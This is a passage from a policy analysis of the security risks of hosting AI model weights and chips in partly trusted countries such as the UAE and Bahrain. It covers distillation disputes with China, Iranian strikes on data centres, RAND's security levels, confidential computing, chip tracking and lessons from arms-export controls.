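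Distillation transfers selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs computing power for the training. It is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

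On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in breach of the American companies' terms. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

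The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale, the evasion of restrictions and the targeting of proprietary abilities, which they called the core of the companies' strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

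The advisory is unusually specific, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025, and those models came out in August and September of that year. This may be only a drafting error, but it matters because outsiders have to take most of the agencies' account on trust.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Neither ministry answered the allegations about particular companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan,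 2026) noted two days after the advisory that the companies had not publicly answered them either.

The two sides had been a little closer in private talks in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one cause alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

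The location of a data centre makes little difference to distillation. A Chinese company can query a model in Virginia as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, so a developer that kept all its weights at home would still face distillation. Hosting abroad adds the risk that a rival takes the whole model.

### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

Stolen weights give the thief an advantage only until they could have got an equally good model another way. The progress of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes, since anyone can download them and the best ones are Chinese.

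*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

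The gap also grows every day until the next open release. On 4 November it was 64 days, the time between Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with the same score. By this measure, a thief who copied Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months before anyone could download an equal model. A thief who needed a month to get the weights out would have had about half as long.

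Other measures give longer gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap for the year so far at four months on its general index. Its page *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October for skill at hacking and computer security. AISI estimated the gap for the same kind of skill at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on public tests, deliberately or not, which would raise a model's score more than its ability.

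These estimates all measure how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's test scores. They do not measure how useful the models are in practice, or what Chinese companies have but have not released. They also count from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a theft from inside a lab could gain the thief several months more than the published gap.

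A thief can do a lot of harm with a lead of a few months when the stolen model has dangerous skills. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best security score, could write working attacks on six Firefox releases using fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. The attacks cost about $1,000 each. A thief with the best closed model would have had even stronger abilities half a year before the public did.

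Weapons keep their value much longer than model weights, as Iran's copies of old American missiles show. Modest obstacles to theft are therefore more useful for models, since a six-month delay would hardly matter for a missile but could remove most of the value of stolen weights. American models' lead is short partly because of distillation, though, if the American agencies are right. If American companies managed to stop it, Chinese models might fall further behind and the weights would become a more attractive target.

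### Law, leverage and insiders

The host country's legal powers matter more for a hosted model than for an exported weapon, which the host already holds. A company that receives a lawful demand for data may have to choose between obeying and losing the right to do business there. In a partly trusted ally, an official working for a rival could also start an inspection that looks routine to everyone else, including the official's own ministers.

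Saudi Arabia and the UAE have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems hosted in the Gulf under their own national laws, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This would deal with lawful demands from a host that keeps its word, but it would do little against a host government that broke its promise or against a spy.

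A host also gains leverage once the data centre is built. A country that buys an F-35 depends on the United States for spare parts, software and mission data, whereas an American company that builds a data centre abroad depends on the host for land, water and large amounts of electricity, and cannot move the building. Turkey showed how exposed a foreign tenant can be when it cut power to the Incirlik air base in 2016, and running a large AI data centre on generators is much harder than running an air base on them.

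Brookings worries that host states could use this leverage in diplomatic disputes or crises. It compares the situation with Taiwan, where the concentration of advanced chip factories has made the whole industry dependent on the island. Brookings doubts that AI data centres will ever be so concentrated, but thinks Washington could still end up with new commitments to defend them. CSIS similarly expected data centres to tie the United States to the Gulf much more closely than official US strategy acknowledged.

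Hosting can also give a country influence over policy. In 2024 the analyst Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the more computing power is abroad, the less say the United States has in whether people use it responsibly. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, for instance, uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, but the Emirati government sets the platform's rules.

Both sides have leverage. Gulf governments want American chips, models and cloud companies for their own economic plans, and a data centre soon becomes less useful without new chips. Which side has more leverage probably depends on how much of its computing power an American company has put in one country.

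Insiders are a danger everywhere, including in the United States, but a company may find them harder to vet abroad. A workforce report cited by Just Security found that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States. Most of the UAE specialists' records are therefore presumably in other countries, some of which may not cooperate with a background check. Pilz also pointed out that American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft abroad. None of this shows that Emirati data centres employ more spies than American ones, and there are no public figures for either.

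### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 are the clearest evidence so far that a host's territory can come under attack. In the first attack, on 1 March, drones hit the two Emirati facilities directly, and another landed near the Bahrain facility and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The resulting outages affected banking, payments and other services (Kahn, 2026).

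At the end of March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the region, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. A day later a strike hit Amazon's cloud facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. By early April Amazon had listed several of its sites in the region as "hard down". Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that a ceasefire began on 17 June and collapsed in July.

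On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for American attacks on Darkhoveyn, the site of an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant. Amazon and the two governments did not confirm the claim, and Amazon's status page showed no new damage, according to BTW Media, though the Bahrain sites were already out of service. *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (Drecksler, 2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reports that Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images did not show how bad it was.

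In September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore some of what it had lost (Arab News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE region's three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power supply, and that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment and remained committed to both countries.

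Customers with copies elsewhere lost time, while those who kept everything in one zone lost their data permanently. An AI developer would presumably keep its weights in several places, so in a similar incident it would lose chips and the ability to serve customers, but not the model. No public report suggests that anyone stole data from the damaged buildings.

The strikes have also reduced the likely returns on new data centres. Just Security's analysts modelled one in the UAE with a six-month construction delay, 10 percent higher building costs and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Even under these fairly mild assumptions, the likely returns fell below those of building in the United States. Stronger buildings and air defences can reduce the danger, but they add to the cost, and Brookings doubts they would withstand repeated waves of cheap drones or attacks on the power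 supply.

An enemy can also isolate a data centre without hitting it. In 2024, cuts to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthi movement denied responsibility, and ships' anchors also damage cables there.

### Inference, training and research

How serious these risks are depends heavily on what the data centre does. Every new inference site is another place where a thief could steal a model's weights. But the developer has usually already released the model there, and an open-weight equivalent may be only months away. An attack on the site interrupts service until customers can move to another one, as most of Amazon's customers did.

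A training site holds unreleased model weights, training data and the software that produces the model. A thief who took them would gain the longest possible lead and learn something about how to make the next model. An attack on the site could stop the developer's most important project. The developer could resume from saved copies only if it had a comparable number of chips elsewhere, and few companies have a spare cluster of that size.

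Research is easy to overlook because much of it looks like inference. Engineers run unreleased models to test ideas, compare versions and produce data for further training. Brookings therefore groups this work with training, although it uses the same kind of computation as serving customers. A rule that allowed "inference" abroad without specifying whose requests the machines may answer could also permit a company's most sensitive experiments.

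Companies have more reason to put inference abroad than training, so how quickly demand for foreign sites grows depends partly on how much of the world's AI computing goes to inference. The International Energy Agency thinks AI's energy use has already shifted decisively toward inference, while the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear in 2025.

Brookings does not think any of these risks necessarily makes hosting abroad unacceptable. It argues that governments should decide which assets and kinds of work may go to which countries, and on what conditions. These decisions would depend on whether an American or a foreign company runs the site, what the site is for and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. The project has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world, although Brookings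 attributes the views to the authors alone.

The argument is reasonable, because serving a released model from an American-run site is much less dangerous than training a new one in a building that somebody else controls. But Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of the threats are, though it plans to in later papers. Meanwhile, companies and governments are choosing sites without a public estimate.

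## What protections have been proposed or adopted for models hosted abroad?

Companies describe the security of their foreign data centres in general terms, which makes it hard to tell a strong site from a weak one. The closest thing to a common measure is the five-level scale for protecting model weights in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which attackers could manage each one. They used these estimates to work out what a developer would need to do to stop each class of attacker.

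### RAND's five security levels

Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
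| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence services | Confidential computing where available, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

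A site needs at least SL4 if the likely thief is a rival's intelligence service. SL3 should stop a disgruntled technician acting alone, but a technician recruited by a foreign service can draw on that service's expertise.

The scale also assumes a reasonably trustworthy host country. RAND's researchers mostly considered foreign states stealing weights in secret. They warn that protection will be "significantly harder" than their analysis implies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The same locks, guards and software may therefore protect a model less well in one country than in another, and the scale does not adjust for this.

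The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of employees with access to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers the levels as information for security teams, and no public authority appears to certify which level a company has reached.

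In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest level on its security scale, impossible for the time being and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. A July 2026 RAND report suggested that most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures in place. That report also extends the approach to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build a model.

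### A data centre with a single purpose

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for reaching SL5 with finished models. Engineers would build the facility from scratch and divide it into separate systems, so that someone who broke into one would not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, would link the systems. The facility still has to take in requests and send out answers, so the rules for moving data between its parts are critical. RAND wants engineers to verify those rules formally, which means proving mathematically that they work as specified instead of relying on tests alone. Designers would also leave out every feature the facility does not need, down to the level of circuits.

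RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In March, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young had described a similar site in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). It would have no networking, few people on the premises and tight limits on what may enter, and its users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young saw "limited upside" in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

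RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024 and feasible two years later because it was considering a different kind of system. Its 2024 researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The new design largely avoids that problem by giving up most of the conveniences of an ordinary data centre.

The facility is still a proposal. RAND thinks it could be built now with proven technologies and urges interested parties to start on detailed designs and prototypes. Nobody appears to have announced a working one, so there is no practical evidence of its cost or response time.

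The design would suit few of the sites that companies are building abroad, because companies put inference near foreign customers mainly to answer them quickly, and they replace models every few months. An allied military that wanted a frontier model for a few sensitive tasks might accept slow answers and old software. A small staff would also give a rival fewer people to try to recruit, though the host country would still control the electricity.

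NIST, the American standards agency, has published a draft guideline that describes threats to AI data centres and possible solutions, but it is not binding. The think tank IFP has proposed security guidelines specifically for model weights and a prototype in a government facility.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 say about the UAE

The largest project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on the American-Emirati AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), an announcement on the Emirati president's website. The network company Cisco will contribute "zero-trust" security, which requires users and devices to keep verifying their identity even inside the network.

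In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026 and suggested that the full site could serve users within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for this first stage were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering its commissioning phase, so it probably does not serve customers yet.

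In *OpenAI for Countries*, a short statement on security, OpenAI makes three commitments for its foreign partnerships:

- It will protect its models in several layers, including security built into the hardware, and strengthen the protection as the models become more capable.
- It will approve and continuously monitor everyone who has access to its information systems, intellectual property or models.
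- It will assess the risk before each deployment of a new model, since some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations.

The commitment on staff may not cover everyone on site. Guards and cooling engineers don't need accounts on OpenAI's systems, and G42 may employ many of them. The third commitment is potentially the most useful, because it lets OpenAI serve an older model from Abu Dhabi while keeping the newest at home. But OpenAI itself decides whether a site is suitable, and it earns money from serving customers there. All three commitments are company policies that have been adopted but not tested, because the site has barely opened.

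In November 2025 Microsoft said that its earlier export licences had let it install chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 processors in the UAE, and that new licences allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. It was using its chips there to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open models.

This is the best public evidence that the weights of closed American models are already in the Gulf, since a machine needs the weights to answer requests. It doesn't show whether those include the weights of the most capable models, because Microsoft did not name any versions and a cloud company can pass a request to a data centre in another country.

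Microsoft also reported almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 nationalities, including nearly 100 engineers. These figures cover its whole business there, and Microsoft did not say who works in the data centres. G42 owns at least one of the data centre buildings, so some of the people who guard and maintain it probably work for G42.

The licences seem to have improved security. Microsoft said it did "substantial work" to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, predicted in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* that this work would open the way for other large cloud companies. The July 2026 rule has since ended such conditions for approved companies in the UAE.

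G42 has described its safeguards in more detail than the other two. Its Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 says it developed under the guidance of both governments, includes restricted physical and digital access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation of regulated equipment from other equipment. G42 modelled the controls on the American government's security catalogue. After the November 2025 approvals, the company said this system would govern its licensed chips, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. The evidence that the controls are in place comes from G42 itself, and no independent assessment appears to be public. Since the July rule, G42 has been free to relax them.

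Humain must still meet the security and reporting conditions of its November 2025 approval. The approval covered the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for Humain alone, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 do not use RAND's scale in these accounts. OpenAI's hardware protections resemble some of the SL4 measures, but its description is too general to place a site on the scale. The missing details would matter most for assessing the protections meant to stop an intelligence service.

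The UAE reportedly plans to split the campus into several smaller sites, which would limit the damage from one missile. But if each site held a copy of the same weights, a thief would need to breach only the least secure one.

### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect a model's weights in storage and on the way to a data centre, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine could then try to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides its contents from the rest of the machine and from its operator.

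The developer also needs to know that nobody has altered the software inside the sealed part. The chip therefore issues a cryptographic statement of which program is running, and the developer can withhold the key to the weights if that program is not the approved one. Irregular, a security company, explains that these statements let parties confirm that the program will not copy or leak confidential data. In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish protecting a customer's data from protecting the model. A developer needs the second kind of protection in a foreign data centre that somebody else runs.

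RAND's specialists agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. Nvidia's version has since extended this protection from ordinary processors to the GPUs that run AI models, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has said in its published accounts of the UAE that it uses confidential computing to protect weights there.

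Running a model on several kinds of chip also makes its weights harder to protect. As elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design, and weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. American policy encourages exports of complete AI packages, which could spread the same model across more kinds of equipment in more countries.

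Researchers have found weaknesses in confidential computing when an attacker has physical possession of the hardware. In a partly trusted ally, the host or a local company has the machines, so physical attack is the main reason to want the protection. Confidential computing can still stop a dishonest administrator who has only a password, and it may delay a better-equipped thief, much as anti-tamper engineering does for a weapon. RAND treats it as one part of SL4, alongside guards, monitoring and strict limits on how fast data can leave.

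Much of the enthusiasm also comes from a small group. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, and Irregular and Anthropic published the paper on confidential inference together. They know the subject well, but buyers would benefit from tests by people who do not work for the developers.

### Checking where the chips are

Location verification is meant to let regulators check whether an exported chip is still where it should be. In the strictest form, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

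CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compared tracking chips by signals with other methods, including video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. The researchers judged signals and physical inspections the most feasible, with signals cheaper as the number of chips grows. They recommended a central system run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, with inspectors to follow up its leads. They described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". They also thought tracking by signals had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

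Location verification has the same main weakness for hosted models as serial-number checks have for weapons. A chip can pass every check while a Chinese company rents it or a thief copies the weights from the same server. Location verification protects weights only indirectly, by making it harder to remove a machine that still holds them.

The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could require signals that help verify a chip's location, or it could settle for periodic audits. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, with the final text due in December, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security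 Act*. Location checks are therefore not yet a legal requirement.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Pentagon's checks on exported weapons have the same weakness, because embassies announce visits in advance. The committee's text would let the department choose a strict method, but the chip industry would have a year to argue for a lenient one.

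The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has also questioned whether the technology works, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass and the association wants to stop it, so neither is neutral. A trial would be better evidence, and CSET proposes starting with one in which companies test their own preferred methods.

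Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in certain shipments at high risk of diversion to China. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute, Hussain (2026) proposed making trackers a formal part of the agreement with the UAE and tying future shipments to compliance. The July 2026 rule gave up much of the leverage needed to do this.

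G42 says it intends to verify the location of its American chips and to track their use cryptographically. If it succeeded, it could show regulators what work the chips had done as well as where they were. So far it has only announced the plan, and it would be reporting on itself unless it let American officials check the records.

### Agreements and audits

Before the United States shares military secrets, the recipient's government promises to protect them and agrees to let American specialists visit. The best-known agreement on AI in the Gulf, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is between two companies despite its title. Microsoft and G42 signed it in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft calls it a binding framework "between two private companies", which they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

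Microsoft and G42 have agreed to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards. The agreement has been adopted, but its text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may inspect the sites or who pays for a breach. Microsoft also owns part of G42, which gives it reason to notice problems early but also to settle them quietly.

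The campus also rests on a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hussain reported in January 2026 that the framework included joint commitments to protect critical technologies, and that the two sides were still trying to set up working groups to monitor them. He added that the UAE is the only Gulf state with a system for controlling exports of goods with civilian and military uses, which could spare Washington some enforcement work. Chavez's 2025 brief for CSET found significant gaps in governance and oversight in the administration's AI partnerships abroad, and no later public document shows that the working groups have filled them.

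An audit right is more useful if the auditor does not have to rely on the host's records. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes data centres whose condition outsiders can check. Third parties would see cryptographic statements produced by the chips, combined with evidence from tamper-evident cameras and access logs. This might suit a host that resents foreign inspectors, since fewer of them would need to visit. No Gulf operator appears to have adopted the proposal.

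### Data embassies

A contract cannot override the host country's law, including its powers to demand data. Data embassies (called digital embassies in Saudi and UAE proposals) are a legal answer to this problem.

In 2017 Estonia made the first well-known arrangement of this kind, agreeing with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government data there in a facility that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. Estonia wanted its state to keep working if an enemy occupied its territory or disabled its computers. The arrangement depends on the host being unusually trustworthy, which a partly trusted ally is not.

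Bahrain went further in 2018 with a law that lets the legal systems of approved foreign countries govern data that customers from those countries store with cloud companies in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would offer several kinds of data embassy, for foreign governments and for companies. Estonia and Bahrain have adopted their arrangements, while the Saudi one began as a proposal.

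If such a law required the host's police to ask permission to enter, they could be slower to catch a spy working inside. Governments designed these arrangements mainly for the data of states and cloud customers, and no court is known to have had to decide whether they also cover a company's own model weights.

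## Which defence practices carry over to hosting AI, and which do not?

A defence practice is worth copying for AI only if the reason it works for weapons also holds for chips or model weights. Often it holds for one and not the other, because a chip can be in only one place at a time, while a thief can copy weights without removing the originals.

### Judging the damage first

Under NDP-1, the American policy on sharing military secrets, officials have to consider whether losing a technology would be an unreasonable risk, whoever receives it. The test is useful because nobody can be sure of finding every spy in an allied government or a foreign data centre. It matters more for model weights than for most weapons because the owner cannot recover weights once they are lost.

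The test is easier to apply to AI in one respect. To estimate how long a stolen missile design would help a rival, officials have to guess at progress inside secret foreign laboratories. For stolen model weights, they can look at how long freely downloadable models have taken to match closed ones, recently two to ten months depending on the measure. A model that fails the test at release might pass it later the same year, even if the host country's security has not improved.

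It is harder to say what a rival could do with a model in the meantime. Unlike a missile, which does one job, a general-purpose model can do thousands, and its developer may still be finding out what it can do after customers have started using it.

The damage from losing a chip is smaller and easier to predict, since each chip adds a known amount of computing power. Officials are now considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so they could hardly call the loss of a few in Abu Dhabi an unreasonable risk. Losing newer chips, or a very large number of older ones, would be harder to accept.

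### Surveying security before release

Before the United States shares military secrets, its specialists may visit the recipient to check how it vets staff, stores documents and keeps records. Such visits should work at least as well for AI, because a data centre is a single site with a fence, a staff list and entry records, whereas an air force keeps its secrets at many bases and offices.

The Commerce Department has already made some chip exports depend on a prior security check, as in an arms sale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a 2024 rule that opened the "validated end-user" programme to data centres in certain countries. Once an operator met strict requirements for physical and cyber security, American companies could ship chips to its data centre under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment.

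Under the July 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the UAE, an Emirati firm that wants to join the list of approved buyers asks the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, according to the Federal Register. The published text does not require a site inspection or give the Pentagon a part in the decision, although the Pentagon would lead the review if the UAE government asked to buy a missile.

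Surveys depend on having enough inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip rules, lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, an article by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department had asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $171 million to $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The bureau's chief still described enforcement as understaffed when the UAE rule came out, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

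The arms process's security clearance checks would be harder to copy. Under the 1992 Department of Defense directive, officials may not share classified information with a foreigner until that person's government has confirmed in writing that they have the right clearance. Microsoft's staff in the UAE come from 40 nationalities. The Emirati government could vouch for its own citizens, but it would know much less about the past of a foreign engineer who arrived last year.

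### Operating access without the know-how

A buyer of American weapons learns how to operate and maintain them but not how to make them. A developer that runs a finished model in a data centre abroad withholds the same kind of know-how almost automatically, because the weights reveal little about how to make the model.

Withholding know-how protects less in AI than in arms exports, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the working product, while a thief who steals a fighter's manual still has no fighter. It therefore protects the developer's next model but not the current one. It also stops working if the developer trains models abroad, because the software and data that produce a model then have to be at the site.

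Giving a foreign customer remote access to a model reveals less of the technology than hosting the model abroad. The Department of Defense directive has a similar rule for foreign governments that want to test classified American equipment, which they normally have to do at an American installation or under other strict American control. Officials can let a single item go abroad for testing, but only if the test would reveal no technology that the United States would refuse to license for manufacture in that country. A foreign customer who sends requests to a model in Virginia is in much the same position as a visiting test crew, since both can use the technology without taking it home.

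### Weaker and older versions

The United States exports Abrams tanks without the uranium armour that protects its own. This approach works when the secret part can be removed, and preparing the export version takes time and money. AI developers can follow it more easily because they already have last year's model, and usually several smaller ones, to host abroad instead of their best. Older models are also more likely to pass the test of unreasonable risk, since a thief gains little from weights that are no better than those anyone can download for free.

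The main drawback of hosting only older models abroad is that customers want the newest one. A developer can partly get around this by serving an older model from the host country and the newest from servers at home, which has no equivalent in arms sales. But customers that must by law process their data inside the host country, such as some hospitals and ministries, could not use the newest model, and they may be the reason the developer built there.

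### American custody

American troops guard the nuclear bombs at NATO bases in Europe, so the host country's officers cannot reach the bombs without getting past Americans. The same reasoning supports having American companies run their own data centres abroad. If a company's employees control the machines and decide who may log in, a spy in the host's government has to recruit one of them or break in.

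A stored bomb needs few visitors, but a data centre needs a steady stream of technicians and processes requests from strangers all day. Soldiers at an American base answer to American commanders, often under an agreement that limits the host's jurisdiction over them, whereas a company's employees are subject to the host's ordinary law. In Abu Dhabi, custody is also divided, because the Emirati firm G42 is building the campus where OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computers.

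Custody protects secrets better than it keeps the service running. In 2016, Turkish authorities cut the power to an American air base without touching anything the Americans were guarding. According to Brookings, no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. The July rule does help American operators a little with physical security, by letting their UAE subsidiaries import thermal-imaging cameras and other security equipment without individual licences.

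### Counting chips

Inspectors check missiles' serial numbers to find out whether any are missing. This method also suits AI chips well, perhaps better than it suits missiles. A rival would gain mostly from using a chip, since few factories could copy it, and a chip that responds to a location signal can be checked between inspections.

Counting chips does not show who is using them, however. The rule of November 2026 covers large rentals to Chinese companies, and according to Morrison Foerster it applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule resembles the promise in an arms contract to use a weapon only for agreed purposes. Officials would have to enforce it by checking customer records, because the chips would all still be in place.

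Counting weights is pointless. An inspector who finds the developer's copy intact has learned nothing about whether there is another.

### Anti-tamper and recall

Anti-tamper engineering delays a rival in two stages. The rival must first open the weapon without destroying it, then understand and reproduce what is inside. Stealing model weights involves hardly any second stage, because thieves with a readable copy can run it as soon as they have suitable chips and can share it at no cost. Encrypting the weights and sealing them inside the processor can slow only the first stage.

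Even a short delay helps, because a stolen model soon loses its lead over freely available ones. Evidence of tampering also helps, because a developer who learns that somebody has opened a server can stop sending new models to that site.

Recall does not carry over to AI at all. A host that returns a weapon no longer has it, even if a rival has already studied it. But if a host government returned a disk of stolen weights, or promised to delete them, nobody could verify that it had kept no copy. The ban on passing American weapons to a third country would be similarly weak if applied to weights, because officials cannot trace a file as they sometimes trace a missile by its serial number.

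### Cutting off support

A weapon comes with most of what it needs to work. The seller can withhold only what the weapon will need later, such as spare parts or new software, so a cutoff takes effect only when the buyer needs them. Iran flew its American F-14s for decades after 1979, and even an F-35 can still fly the day after the United States stops helping.

Customers who use a model over the internet need the supplier's servers for every answer, so they lose access as soon as the supplier refuses their requests. Anthropic could therefore suspend two models for all its customers after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 without having to recover anything from them.

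A model on an American-run site abroad falls between the two. The operator can stop the service and delete the weights as long as its staff or its remote connection can still reach the machines, but it may lose both kinds of access if the host seizes the building. Chips that a local firm owns are closer to the F-14s because they keep working with the software they already have, though the buyer will eventually want newer chips.

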